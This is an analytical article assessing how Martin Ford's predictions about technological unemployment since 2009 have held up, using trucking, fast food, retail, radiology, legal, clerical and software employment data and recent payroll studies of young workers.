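# Martin Ford's automation forecasts and how they have held up

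## Ford's argument and the dates he has put on it, 2009 to 2026

Martin Ford is an American writer and the founder of a Silicon Valley software firm. Since 2009 he has argued that computers and robots will take over so much ordinary work that many people will be unable to find other jobs, a condition known as technological unemployment.

Ford first made the case in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), which he self-published during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. It sold a little over 10,000 copies and helped him find a trade publisher. *Rise of the Robots* (2015) reached a much larger audience, becoming a New York Times bestseller and winning the Financial Times prize for business book of the year. He followed it with *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a set of conversations with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs, and *Rule of the Robots* (2021). An updated edition of *Rise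 of the Robots* came out in June 2026.

Ford's argument has hardly changed in seventeen years. His predicted timing has shifted somewhat, mostly earlier, but he has given a year or a range of years in only a few of his statements about it.

### The argument

Ford started from the claim that most people's work, including that of many college graduates, uses only a small part of what a person can do, which he thought was why so many jobs are boring. A machine that can match that small part can therefore replace the worker, even if it is very bad at everything else.

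In 2015 Ford proposed replacing "routine" with "predictable" as the word for jobs vulnerable to automation. His test was whether a newcomer could learn the job just by reading a full log of a worker's past tasks. If so, an algorithm may someday learn it too, and employers are already collecting the records. By 2026 he was using the word "specialized". In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an excerpt from the new edition that *In These Times* ran in August 2026, he argues that virtually all jobs are specialized, so wide automation does not require a machine with general human ability.

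Through most of industrial history, machines were tools, and a better tool made the person using it more productive and better paid. Ford thinks this arrangement rests on the assumptions that machines need operators and that the average person can learn to be one. In his view, both assumptions fail once machines can run by themselves, at which point "capital becomes labor".

Ford doubts that the economy will produce new kinds of jobs for displaced workers. He listed the 28 occupations that had at least a million American workers each in 2006, from retail salespersons to security guards. Together they covered 38 percent of employment, and he could find only one, fast-food work, that could not have existed in 1930. In 2015 he added that new industries tend to use labor-saving technology from the start, and that Google and Facebook grew enormous with few employees for their size. The list shows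 that technology created few new job titles, but also that old occupations kept employing tens of millions of people through eight decades of mechanization. For Ford's forecast to hold, those old occupations would also have to shrink.

The last step of the argument gave Ford's first book its title. He imagines the world market as a tunnel full of moving lights. Each light is a person with an income, and its brightness shows how much that person can spend. The panels along the walls are businesses that want to sell to them. He then assumes that machines take over perhaps 40 or 50 percent of typical jobs and that the people who held them find no other work. The first firms to automate do well, because their costs fall while their sales hold up. As more firms follow, lights go out and sales drop, because the workers each firm dismissed were other firms' customers. Firms cut more jobs to survive,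 and the tunnel gets darker. The rich cannot make up the lost sales, since even a rich person does not buy forty cell phones. In a June 2015 interview with National Geographic, Ford made the same argument without the metaphor, saying that people who lose their jobs or part of their pay buy less, so demand falls.

Ford also expects demand to slump faster than automation replaces workers. People who still have jobs will see others lose theirs, fear for their own incomes and stop spending, so gradual automation could cause demand to collapse suddenly.

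The tunnel is a thought experiment about what would follow from mass displacement, so it can't show that mass displacement will happen, and even the consequence is open to argument. Ford himself says that the wages an employer stops paying go partly to the owners and partly to customers through lower prices. In his own example, automation and other technical progress cut the cost of a $100 product to $60, with the wage component falling from $40 to $10. If prices follow costs, every buyer who still has an income has money left over for something else. Total demand then depends on how many such buyers remain and on what the owners do with their gains, neither of which a thought experiment can determine.

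Ford answers the point about prices by arguing that manufactured goods take a fairly small share of household spending, and that cheap gadgets do not help someone who cannot pay for housing or health care. He proposes that the government tax back the lost wages, $30 per unit in the example, and pay them out to consumers as income. In later years he has argued for a basic income.

### Software jobs and hardware jobs

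To work out which jobs would be automated first, Ford divided them by the technology required. A program alone could take over a "software job", running on a computer much like the one already on the worker's desk. Automating a "hardware job" requires a machine that moves.

Ford concluded that a radiologist was at greater risk of losing work to automation than a housekeeper. The radiologist trains for at least thirteen years after high school, but the work consists largely of examining images whose scale and orientation are known in advance, often to find the one thing that looks out of place. The housekeeper needs no formal education, yet a robot that tidied a home would have to recognize hundreds or thousands of objects, lying at any angle and tangled together, and know where each belongs. Ford discussed in detail how hard it would be to put a pair of sunglasses back in its case.

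Hardware jobs vary in how easily they can be automated. Machines took over assembly-line work long ago. Auto mechanics seemed safe to Ford for the time being, because they handle thousands of different parts in varying states of repair and sometimes diagnose a fault by its smell. He placed supermarket shelf stockers in between, because they work on smooth floors with bar-coded goods that each have a fixed place. He also named a smaller group, "interface jobs", held by clerks who copy, collate and fax information because one organization's paper documents aren't compatible with another's computer.

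Under this scheme, education should give little protection, since the years a person needs to learn a job have almost nothing to do with how hard it is to automate. Highly paid office work may also be automated early, because software needs no expensive machinery and replacing a highly paid worker saves more money.

A program also doesn't have to do the whole job to replace workers. Ford reasoned that if software handles 20 percent of a radiologist's routine work, a hospital can immediately do without one radiologist in five. This is true only if the number of scans stays the same. If cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans, the fifth radiologist keeps working. Ford's larger dispute with economists also depends on whether demand expands.

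### The "Luddite fallacy" and Ford's replies

Economists call the belief that machines cause lasting, economy-wide unemployment the Luddite fallacy, after the movement of 1811 that resisted textile machinery. They argue that automation makes goods cheaper, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and the producers of those things hire. Some workers lose their jobs because their skills are out of date, but total employment holds up. Ford takes his statement of this view from the economist William Easterly, who argues that better technology means the same number of workers produce more.

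Ford accepts that customers' spare money has created new jobs so far, and he describes the mechanism fairly. He argues that it depends on some industries remaining labor-intensive, because those are the ones that hire when customers have more to spend. Once those industries automate too, and most new industries start with few workers, the extra spending will, in his view, buy more machines. He calls the moment when job losses exceed new hiring a tipping point, and says an economy cannot become almost fully automated without passing through one.

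That last remark is true, but it assumes near-full automation, which is in dispute, and it doesn't indicate when that would happen. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the word "fallacy" suggests. Both sides accept that displaced workers need labor-intensive industries to go to. They disagree about how long such industries will last, which is an empirical question.

The first book was weak on evidence. Ford admitted that a reader might call his ideas a theory "still lacking in substantial supporting evidence", and said he could not expect anyone to accept them based on the book alone. He had projected trends in computing instead of analyzing economic data, and he defended that choice. Computing power doubles roughly every two years, and a quantity that keeps doubling looks flat for a long time before it shoots up. A penny doubled daily, for example, is worth about $164 on day fifteen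 and over five million dollars on day thirty. Ford argued that economists who study past data are looking at the flat part, and that by the time their statistics show the effect, it will be very late.

This is a reasonable warning about extrapolation, but it makes the forecast hard to check, because stable labor statistics no longer count as evidence against it. The doubling also applies only to computers. How fast employers use computing power to replace workers also depends on cost, liability, unions and customers, all of which Ford says could slow the process.

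By 2015 Ford was relying more on data, and he opened his second book with national figures on pay, job creation and the share of income going to labor. That May he answered skeptical reviewers, including the economist Robin Hanson, in the interview that accompanies IEET's *Are We Heading for a Jobless Future?* (2015). He has never accepted the Luddite label. He described himself on the Modern CTO podcast as "essentially an optimist about artificial intelligence" who expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

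### What Ford has said about timing

The 2009 book contains more dates than anything Ford has published since. In the introduction, he wrote that machines might begin to approach the specialized competence that routine jobs require "within a decade or two", which means between 2019 and 2029. He also considered a child born in 2009 who would live 80 years, until 2089. He thought no one could be confident that machines would not automate the bulk of typical people's jobs before that year, and he expected most of the trends he described to arrive long before it.

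A later chapter imagines an economy with 75 percent unemployment "far into the future." Ford used this scenario to stress-test his income scheme, reasoning that a policy that worked there would work in milder conditions. He did not predict 75 percent unemployment by 2089.

The most useful passage for checking Ford's forecasts is in the appendix. Under the heading "The Next 10-20 years", which again means 2019 to 2029, he listed eleven developments that would count as reasonable evidence that the economy was on the path he described. He also drew a curve of average income that rises as machines improve and falls as they become autonomous. He said that if he had to bet, he would put 2009 close to the peak, with growing economic effects and weak long-term growth to follow. If the trends did not develop, he said, it would most likely be because he had "gotten the timing wrong".

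In 2015 Ford wrote that his first book, from 2009, had underestimated how rapidly things would move. He gave two examples. He had suggested in the book that collision-avoidance systems might "over time" develop into self-driving technology, and within a year Google showed a car that could drive itself in traffic. He had also used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as his main example of AI, and IBM then produced Watson, which won at the television quiz Jeopardy!

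Both examples are demonstrations in which engineers reached a technical milestone early, and they provide little evidence of when an employer would replace anyone. Ford's forecast is about jobs, so a year of fast progress on prototypes justifies an earlier date only if adoption keeps pace.

When a program from the AI company DeepMind defeated one of the world's top Go players in 2016, Ford wrote in the Financial Times that machines were encroaching on the human ability to make complex decisions and to learn. He was more cautious about physical work. In Michigan Tech's interview *Rise of the Robots* (2017), he called a robot that could do a nurse's rounds "still science fiction, for sure". He also told economists who trust people to adapt that adapting would first require preparation. In *A Wary Futurist's Take On Robots And The Future of Work* (2017), he granted that technology had so far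 left people better off on balance.

Ford's 2021 book compares AI to electricity, a utility that ends up inside every industry. In *Rule of the Robots*, a blog review of the book, Bidrohi (2026) concludes that Ford underestimated how quickly AI would advance and overestimated how severe some of the economic consequences would be in the short run. This is one reader's verdict, but it distinguishes how fast the technology advances from how fast it affects employment, which Ford tends not to do.

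OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 strengthened his conviction. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful and unusually efficient competitor, which Ford took as proof that capable AI would become cheap and available everywhere. He responded by giving away the 2009 book. In *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, he called it "quite prescient" and warned that the impact on jobs "may come much sooner and more suddenly than we expect". To show its foresight, he quoted a passage predicting that artificial intelligence would be the computer industry's next "killer app", the program that makes people buy the hardware. He was right about that well before most people, but the forecast was about what the industry would sell, and it could come true without any net loss of jobs.

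Ford made three further statements in 2026, and not all of them agree. In Puls Biznesu's *Początek końca kapitalizmu?* (2026), the Polish version of a June interview for the Danish business paper Børsen, he said that a significant part of society will inevitably be unable to find traditional work "in the longer run", and that the change could come faster than people expect. In the excerpt from the new edition, he says that when white-collar workers lose their jobs will depend largely on the progress of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The dates in that excerpt are other people's forecasts. Ford cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and warned in May 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within a few years. He also reports that many AI experts expect human-level machines in about five years, and that others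 are far more skeptical.

In the third statement, an August interview that shares its title with the book, *Rise of the Robots* (2026), Ford argues that AI will not take most jobs until models learn on the job. This is in tension with his 2015 test, which assumed that an algorithm could teach itself from a good record of past work. If most jobs also require learning in the workplace, a job that passes the old test is not necessarily at immediate risk, and machines could be very capable for some time before they displace most workers.

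### Which of these claims can fail

Ford gave his forecasts the same time frame, "the coming years and decades", in 2009, 2015 and 2026. In 2009 he expected technology to disrupt the economy in that period, in 2015 he expected progress to surprise nearly everyone, and in 2026 he wrote that AI and robotics would reshape the job market. Each repetition moves the end of the period later. A reader in 2009 who took "decades" to mean at least two could have called the claim overdue in 2029, but on the same reading the 2026 edition extends it to the middle of the century.

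| Claim | Made in | Falls due | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines begin to approach the competence that routine jobs need | 2009 | 2019–2029 | No such machines by 2029 |
| Eleven indicators of an automating economy | 2009 | 2019–2029 | Most of them absent in 2029 |
| Machines automate the bulk of typical jobs, and new jobs within most people's reach do not replace them | 2009 | Before 2089 | Plentiful ordinary work in 2089 |
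| Technology disrupts the job market | 2009, 2015, 2026 | "Coming years and decades" | Nothing, at any particular date |
| AI takes most jobs only after models learn on the job | 2026 | No date | Mass displacement by models that cannot |

The first claim has already come true, years before Ford's deadline. The 2026 excerpt describes Amazon robots that pick varied items from shelves, and a Microsoft system up to four times as accurate as human doctors on especially hard diagnoses. Ford's claim was modest, since machines only had to "begin to approach" competence at narrow work, but many people in 2009 would have doubted even that.

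Seventeen of the twenty years have now passed, and the indicators are the better test because most of them concern the economy. Ford attached no threshold to any of them, however, so it is unclear how much weakness in consumer spending would count. Some, such as instability in financial markets, trouble in China, and "ugly and irrational political battles", would fit almost any decade. Others have many possible causes, and Ford warned that the new unemployment might at first be hard to tell from the after-effects of the recession. The indicators that deserve the most weight describe something countable that automation would plausibly cause, such as machines doing the work of service industries, worse prospects for graduates, and unemployment that spreads across every level of education.

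Ford also wrote in 2009 that he could be wrong in two ways. His argument could be premature, or it could be fundamentally mistaken, in which case the economy would still employ nearly everyone in 500 years. Nobody alive today will be able to check the second possibility. If the indicators have not appeared by 2029, the 2009 timetable will have been wrong, but Ford could still say that he was early, and the evidence could not disprove it.

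## Trucking, fast food and shops: machines in use and jobs counted

Truck drivers, fast-food staff, cashiers, shop assistants and shelf stockers mostly hold what Ford called hardware jobs. According to the 2006 table in his first book, these five occupations employed 13.7 million people, about a tenth of all American employees. Ford thought that drivers were safe for a while but that shop and restaurant workers would be in trouble much sooner. He has been right about drivers so far, and partly right about shops. In fast food, neither the use of machines nor job losses have reached the scale he expected.

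### Trucks

In 2009 Ford called truck driving a job "likely to be protected for the time being", though he did not think technical limits would protect it in the long run. The military was already paying for trucks that could drive themselves or follow a lead vehicle. But he found it hard to imagine people sharing the road with driverless 50-ton trucks, and he expected resistance from the Teamsters, the union that represents many drivers.

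Ford sped up his timetable in 2015, which was too early for trucks. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, began commercial driverless runs only in May 2025, sixteen years after Ford's first book and ten years after his second.

Aurora's driverless trucks first ran between Dallas and Houston. The company then added night driving and a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, which is hard for a human driver to finish in one day, according to Trucking Dive. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) reports that the company had 10 trucks in December 2025 and cut the fleet early in 2026 while it prepared new hardware. By July it had 25. Its trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June, according to Paxton.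 The company reports no collisions that it blames on its system.

Some of these trucks still carry a person. Two or three weeks after the May 2025 launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, and in July 2026 Paccar's chief executive said the company did not yet plan to take drivers out. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Aurora got around this by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International, and hiring a contractor to refit them. Only a handful of the 25 trucks in July were Internationals, so probably far fewer than 25 ran with an empty cab. An observer may reassure the public and the manufacturer, but the carrier or Aurora still has to pay that person.

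Wallace (2026), in *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports that Kodiak AI, Aurora's main American rival, had delivered 37 trucks to an industrial customer, Atlas, by the end of September, and that these run with no one in the cab. Kodiak had not started driverless highway service by early November, but planned to do so before the end of the year with five trucks for IKEA, on a 219-mile stretch between Dallas and Houston. Volvo and its partners have also launched service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), but Volvo does not plan to remove the driver until early 2027.

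These fleets are far too small to affect employment. Aurora wants 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026. If each did the work of three drivers because it can run day and night, together they would do the work of 600 people, in an occupation that employs about two million. Kodiak's target is 5,000 trucks by the end of 2029, which its chief executive calls aggressive but realistic. On the same assumption, those trucks would replace 15,000 drivers, less than one percent of the occupation.

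TribLive cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 13 percent of heavy trucks on American roads will be self-driving by 2035. Self-driving trucks cover more miles because they don't have to stop for a driver to rest, so the share of driving work lost could be higher than 13 percent. Losses of that size would show up in national job counts.

Ford was right that the Teamsters would fight self-driving trucks. The union backed two California bills that would have required a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. California has since joined the majority of states that permit driverless trucks, as Aurora (2026) told investors in July. Companies must first test there with a driver on board. Aurora has applied for a permit to do so, and Kodiak received one in the third quarter.

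Ford's prediction that drivers would keep their jobs has held up, but he attributed this too much to public unease and the union. The union's resistance does not explain why self-driving trucks took so long in Texas, where the companies chose to start. It was also hard to build a truck that could drive itself safely and to prove that it could. Kodiak AI (2026) put its safety case at 93 percent complete in September and 99 percent by November. The remaining work included checks on the primary and backup controls, simulation and documentation.

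### Fast food

Ford was bolder about restaurants in his 2015 book. He forecast that the next decade, which ended in 2025, was likely to bring an "explosion" of new service automation, potentially putting millions of low-wage jobs at risk.

Ford's main example was Momentum Machines, a San Francisco start-up that had built a hamburger machine. The machine shaped patties from freshly ground meat, grilled them to order, toasted the buns and sliced the tomatoes, onions and pickles, at a rate of about 360 burgers an hour. Momentum's co-founder said it was meant to "completely obviate" workers, whereas most robotics companies say their products will help them. The company planned to sell the machine to restaurants, convenience stores and food trucks.

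Ford also described Kura, a Japanese sushi chain with 262 restaurants, where robots helped make the food, conveyor belts replaced waiters and managers monitored the restaurants from central offices. He concluded from cases like these that a typical fast-food restaurant might eventually cut its staff by half or more. He thought the American market was too saturated for new restaurants to make up for the lost jobs. Government economists had projected nearly half a million new fast-food jobs in the decade to 2022, but Ford warned that many of them might never appear.

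Momentum Machines changed its name to Creator and opened a restaurant in San Francisco in 2018. It sold burgers for about six dollars, and people still took the orders and stocked the machine. The pandemic closed the dining room in 2020. Opening one restaurant fell far short of producing a machine that chains everywhere would have to buy.

Other kitchen robots have mostly handled one task at a time. Miso Robotics' Flippy, which White Castle began trying in 2020, tends the fryer. In 2024, McDonald's ended its trial of an IBM system that took drive-through orders at more than 100 restaurants, even though order-taking should have been easier to automate than cooking because it involves no physical work. Other chains have continued with similar systems. Ford's 2026 edition still describes robots in fast-food restaurants as a future development.

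Ordering kiosks are the part of the forecast that came true. Ford noted that McDonald's had announced plans in 2011 to put touch screens in 7,000 European restaurants, and they have since become common in the United States too. Customers do the cashier's work at a kiosk, but the kiosk doesn't prepare food, so the restaurant can move the cashier to the kitchen or to packing delivery orders. Ford made the same point about cash machines and self-service gas pumps in 2009, when he wrote that automation in customer service is really self-service.

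Ford argued that once one large chain gained a significant advantage from automation, competition would leave the others little choice but to follow. This is a sensible explanation of how kiosks spread. It also suggests that no chain has yet gained much of an advantage from a robot kitchen, because its rivals would have copied the kitchen.

### Shops

Ford's forecast for shops was the most detailed of the three. In 2009 he thought automation was likely to threaten supermarket shelf stockers "fairly soon", and he asked what would become of three and a half million cashiers once automated checkouts worked well. Shop jobs especially worried him because they are "jobs of last resort", which people take after losing work elsewhere.

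Shelf stocking has been automated more slowly than Ford expected. He cited a 2005 report, which Walmart denied, that the company was testing robots to take inventory at night. Walmart later put shelf-scanning robots from Bossa Nova into about 500 stores, then ended the contract in 2020. Those robots only scanned the shelves. Putting a jar in the right place among other jars is harder, and people still do nearly all of the stocking.

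Self-checkout has spread widely, but Dollar General removed it from about 12,000 stores in 2024 because of theft and other losses. Ford had listed theft by customers and employees among the costs that vending machines reduce. A vending machine keeps the goods locked up until the customer pays, whereas self-checkout relies on the customer to scan everything.

By 2015 Ford ranked online shopping first among the forces acting on retail jobs, ahead of vending machines and robots in stores. His best example of a vending machine business was Redbox, which rented films from kiosks. Seven people looked after 189 of its kiosks in the Chicago area, while the video chain Blockbuster had employed about seven people in each store. Redbox's owner went bankrupt in 2024 and the kiosks closed because customers had moved to streaming. Most of the kiosk jobs disappeared, as the clerks' jobs had before them,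 but no advance in robotics was involved.

Ford argued that online shopping would not simply move shop jobs to warehouses, because warehouse work is easier to automate. Amazon had about 1,400 robots from its subsidiary Kiva in 2013 and passed one million robots in 2025, when it employed around 1.5 million people. Ford was right about the robots, but Amazon's workforce grew too because its sales grew so much. Without the robots, it would presumably have needed more people to ship the same number of parcels.

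### The job counts since 2006

Ford took his 2006 table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about how many people they employ in each occupation. The table below compares those figures with the bureau's May 2023 estimates, rounded. The later estimates predate Aurora's first driverless run, but fleets of a few dozen trucks would not visibly change them.

| Occupation | May 2006 | May 2023 | Change |
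|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,673,950 | 2.04 million | +22% |
| Food preparation and serving workers, including fast food | 2,461,890 | 3.68 million | Not comparable |
| Cashiers | 3,479,390 | 3.30 million | −5% |
| Retail salespersons | 4,374,230 | 3.68 million | −16% |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 1,705,450 | 2.87 million | +68%, with caution |
| All employees | 132,604,980 | 151.85 million | +15% |

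The earlier and later figures in the fast-food row are not comparable because the government's 2018 revision of its job categories merged fast-food workers with counter attendants in cafeterias and coffee shops. Adding the roughly half a million attendants employed in 2006 brings the earlier figure to about 3 million, which makes the increase closer to a quarter than a half. Most of that increase had happened by 2015, when the fast-food category alone had about 3.2 million workers, so employment was roughly flat over the years in which Ford expected the explosion. This fits his forecast better than the raw figures do, but staff numbers did not come close to halving, and the pandemic may explain some of the lack of growth.

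The same revision moved stock clerks from the office group to the transport and material moving group and changed the category's name slightly. The bigger difficulty is that the category covers both people who fill supermarket shelves and people who pick orders in warehouses, so a large rise in warehouse picking could hide a fall in shelf stocking.

Ford's doubts look strongest for retail sales jobs. Government economists expected the number of retail salespersons to grow by more than 700,000 in the decade ending in 2020, and Ford thought technology could make that forecast look optimistic. That number fell from about 4.6 million in 2015 to 3.7 million in 2023. If cashier and salesperson jobs had grown as fast as total employment since 2006, there would have been about two million more of them in 2023. Machines did not take all of those jobs, since online competitors closed many stores. Ford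 counted online selling as automation, but it is automation only in a loose sense.

An occupational count can't separate these causes. It also can't show how many people employers would have hired without the machines, so it can rise even when machines have displaced many workers. Automation elsewhere can also add truck driving jobs. Ford described a South Carolina textile mill that employed about 140 people to produce what would have taken more than 2,000 in 1980. He pointed out that such factories bring work back from abroad and create jobs for the drivers who carry their materials and products. Some of the growth in driving jobs may therefore result from automation.

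The survey leaves out the self-employed, which matters in trucking, where many drivers own their trucks. It counts jobs, not hours, so a restaurant that gave each part-timer a shorter shift after installing kiosks would report the same number of workers. The bureau also pools three years of responses, which blurs sudden changes, and it advises against treating the estimates as a consistent time series. A difference of a few percent, such as the fall in cashiers, is therefore weak evidence of a real change, but the fall in salespersons is too large to dismiss.

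### What has held the machines back

In 2009 Ford named product liability as one of the things that would slow automation, using radiology as his example. Thousands of doctors share the risk of misreading a scan, but the maker of a fully automatic system would carry all of it. The same reasoning applies to trucks. According to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance portal, Aurora currently controls its self-driving trucks and carries the insurance itself. The company aims to charge customers more than $2 a mile for this full service. From 2027 it wants to move them to a subscription at more than 85 cents a mile, with the customer buying and running the truck.

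At 85 cents a mile, the driving system would cost about $510 for the run from Fort Worth to El Paso. A carrier would compare that with a driver's pay and benefits, and would also gain from a truck that doesn't have to stop overnight. The offer could be attractive to carriers, but Aurora is far from making money on it. The company took in $2 million and lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics. The trucking company Hirschbach has signed a memorandum of understanding to add 500 Aurora trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028, which will test demand much better than the present fleet does.

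Restaurants have a different problem because their workers earn low wages, which limits how much a machine can save. Momentum Machines estimated that an average fast-food restaurant spent $135,000 a year on the workers who made its hamburgers, and said its device would pay for itself in less than a year. At the median wage Ford gave for the industry, $8.69 an hour, that sum would pay about seven full-time workers. The machine would therefore pay for itself within a year only if it cost less than $135,000 and replaced nearly all seven. If the restaurant still needed most of them to load ingredients, clean up and deal with breakdowns, the machine would take several years to pay for itself, and a chain would have to trust it to keep working that long.

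Ford made most of the points in this argument in 2009. He wrote that employers gain more from replacing highly paid people, and that a housekeeping robot that cleared up only some of the clutter would be of little use. Each person in a small kitchen crew likewise does several jobs, so a robot that takes over one of them may not let the restaurant cut any staff. Ford gave these points too little weight when he wrote about fast food in 2015.

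Long-haul driving has fewer of these complications. A driver does one main task for many hours and earns much more than a fast-food kitchen worker. Paxton notes that carriers find it increasingly hard to hire drivers, so the first driverless trucks may fill vacancies before they displace anyone. Aurora expects its second-generation equipment to cost half as much as the first and to last a million miles. In 2009 Ford thought truck driving was the safest job in this group, but it may be automated before the hamburger cook's job.

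## White-collar work: staffing and payroll records

In 2009 Ford expected automation to "fall heavily on knowledge workers and in particular on highly paid workers", before it affected most manual workers. His main examples included radiologists, lawyers and programmers. He also thought new graduates would suffer disproportionately, and in 2015 he repeated that entry-level jobs were especially vulnerable. So far he looks wrong about radiologists and probably right about graduates.

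### Radiologists

In his 2015 book, Ford wrote that it was easy to imagine machines doing almost all radiology "someday, in the not too distant future". Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar prediction in November 2016 and said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected software to outperform them within five years, or possibly ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

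By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most of these do one narrow task, such as marking a suspected tumor or moving an urgent scan up the queue, and a radiologist still reads the scan and signs the report.

There is no sign of a surplus of radiologists. In a study of 2.9 million outpatient scans of Medicare patients, the wait between scan and reading grew 27 percent from 2023 to 2024 (Imaging Technology News, *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise*, 2026). The study comes from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute. Writing for the institute, Gonzalez (2026) also describes rising use of imaging and heavier workloads in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*. The radiologists' professional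 body founded the institute, so it has an interest in finding a shortage. Still, waits would probably not have lengthened this much if hospitals had radiologists to spare.

Radiologists' pay also suggests a shortage. Ford wrote in 2009 that the average American radiologist made over $300,000, or about $450,000 in today's money. Recent surveys of doctors put the average above $500,000.

Ford expected hospitals to drop one radiologist in five, but a 25 percent rise in the number of scans would be enough to save those jobs. Suppose a hospital group employs 100 radiologists and software takes over 20 percent of the work. If the number of scans stays the same, the group needs only 80 radiologists. If it rises by 25 percent, the group needs 80 × 1.25 = 100 again. More generally, when software takes over a share *s* of the work, staffing stays level if volume grows by *s*/(1 − *s*), so volume would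 have to double if software took over half the work. Growing demand can therefore offset a little automation fairly easily, but offsetting a lot would be difficult. Radiologists' present job security is thus little evidence of what will happen if software learns to do most of the reading.

Ford knew in 2009 that demand for radiologists was still growing because doctors were ordering more scans. He expected that growth to slow as automation and offshoring advanced.

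His calculation also assumes that the software saves as much time as the tasks it performs used to take. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford center for AI in medical imaging, disputes this in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). He says programs that flag possible abnormalities can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which flags are false. MedScout, which sells health-care market data, found that hospitals buy AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists and that insurance payment determines which tools spread, according to a summary of its report in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

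Ford thought courts or legislators might largely remove product liability as an obstacle, and cited a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shields some manufacturers of approved medical devices from lawsuits. But that ruling covers devices that have passed the government's most demanding review, and most AI products for radiology have reached the market by an easier route.

### Lawyers and clerks

Many thousands of American lawyers rarely go to court. They research past cases, write briefs and look for loopholes in contracts. Ford noted in 2009 that teams in India were already doing some of this research. He expected search software to start as a tool for lawyers and eventually replace some of them. He wrote that automating even part of the job would "quickly result in fewer attorneys on the payroll".

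The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 550,000 employed lawyers in 2006 and about 730,000 in 2023, although Ford believed by 2015 that information technology was already significantly eroding their employment. The number of paralegals grew by roughly half over the same period. Ford had assumed that demand was fixed, as he had in radiology, and this assumption is even less safe in law. When legal research gets cheaper, each side in a dispute can afford more of it, and the other side has to respond. These counts end before law firms had much chance to use language models, so they don't show how the newer software will affect employment.

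Clerical work comes closer to what Ford had in mind. The table below uses the 2006 figures from his book and the bureau's May 2023 estimates, rounded.

| Occupation | May 2006 | May 2023 | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 3,026,710 | 2.5 million | −17% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,856,890 | 1.5 million | −19% |
| Secretaries, including executive but not legal or medical | 3,237,910 | 2.2 million | −30% |
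| Customer service representatives | 2,147,770 | 2.9 million | +33% |

The row for secretaries combines two of Ford's categories because the government later moved many assistants from one category to the other. Ford listed 1,750,600 ordinary secretaries and 1,487,310 executive secretaries and administrative assistants.

Total employment grew 15 percent over the same years, so the first three groups' share of it fell considerably. Almost all of this happened before ChatGPT, and the likely causes are more ordinary, such as accounting packages, online forms and managers typing their own letters. The number of office clerks fell by about 1 percent a year, which employers could manage mostly by not replacing people who left.

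By contrast, customer service employment grew. Ford had cited a 2004 article warning that voice software threatened call-center workers even in India and the Philippines. Nineteen years later, the United States alone had about 700,000 more customer service representatives than his 2006 table listed.

### Programmers

In 2009 Ford suggested that a student might "think twice" before choosing software engineering, because companies were sending the work abroad and had begun to automate parts of it. He saw offshoring as a precursor to automation, something employers do when the technology can't yet do the whole job. He also cited a 2006 OECD study which concluded that automation had already eliminated more information technology jobs than offshoring had.

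A student who took this advice would have missed more than a decade of rapid hiring. Between 2006 and 2023, the number of software developers roughly doubled, to more than 1.6 million. The number of people the government classes as computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, fell by about two-thirds over the same period. Some of the change is probably due to new job titles, but the two groups together grew a lot.

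The job market for beginners has since weakened. ABC 17 News carries an analysis by the pay-data company Pave of more than 120,000 employees at large public technology firms. The share of staff aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0 percent in January 2023 to 6.8 percent in July 2025. Pave attributes the drop to AI, but a hiring freeze for any reason would produce much the same result. About half the people in a five-year age band grow too old for it in two and a half years, so if a company hired no young people and lost none, their share would fall from 15 percent to around 7.5.

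Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025) also reports that the entry-level share of jobs fell from 43 to 28 percent in software, from 35 to 22 percent in data work and from 41 to 26 percent in consulting. Again, the figures show that employers are taking on fewer beginners, but not why.

### Young workers in the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out why. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divides them into five groups.

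Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the other three groups it grew about 10 percent. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. (The 13 percent in the study's first version came from a different method, so going from 13 to 19 overstates how much the gap has widened.)

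Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent over the period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4 percent. These gains are far from the mass displacement Ford described.

Employers shrank the young workforce by hiring less. Separation rates, which cover both dismissals and resignations, fell in every group, and among young workers they fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in other jobs. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the records don't include bonuses or stock.

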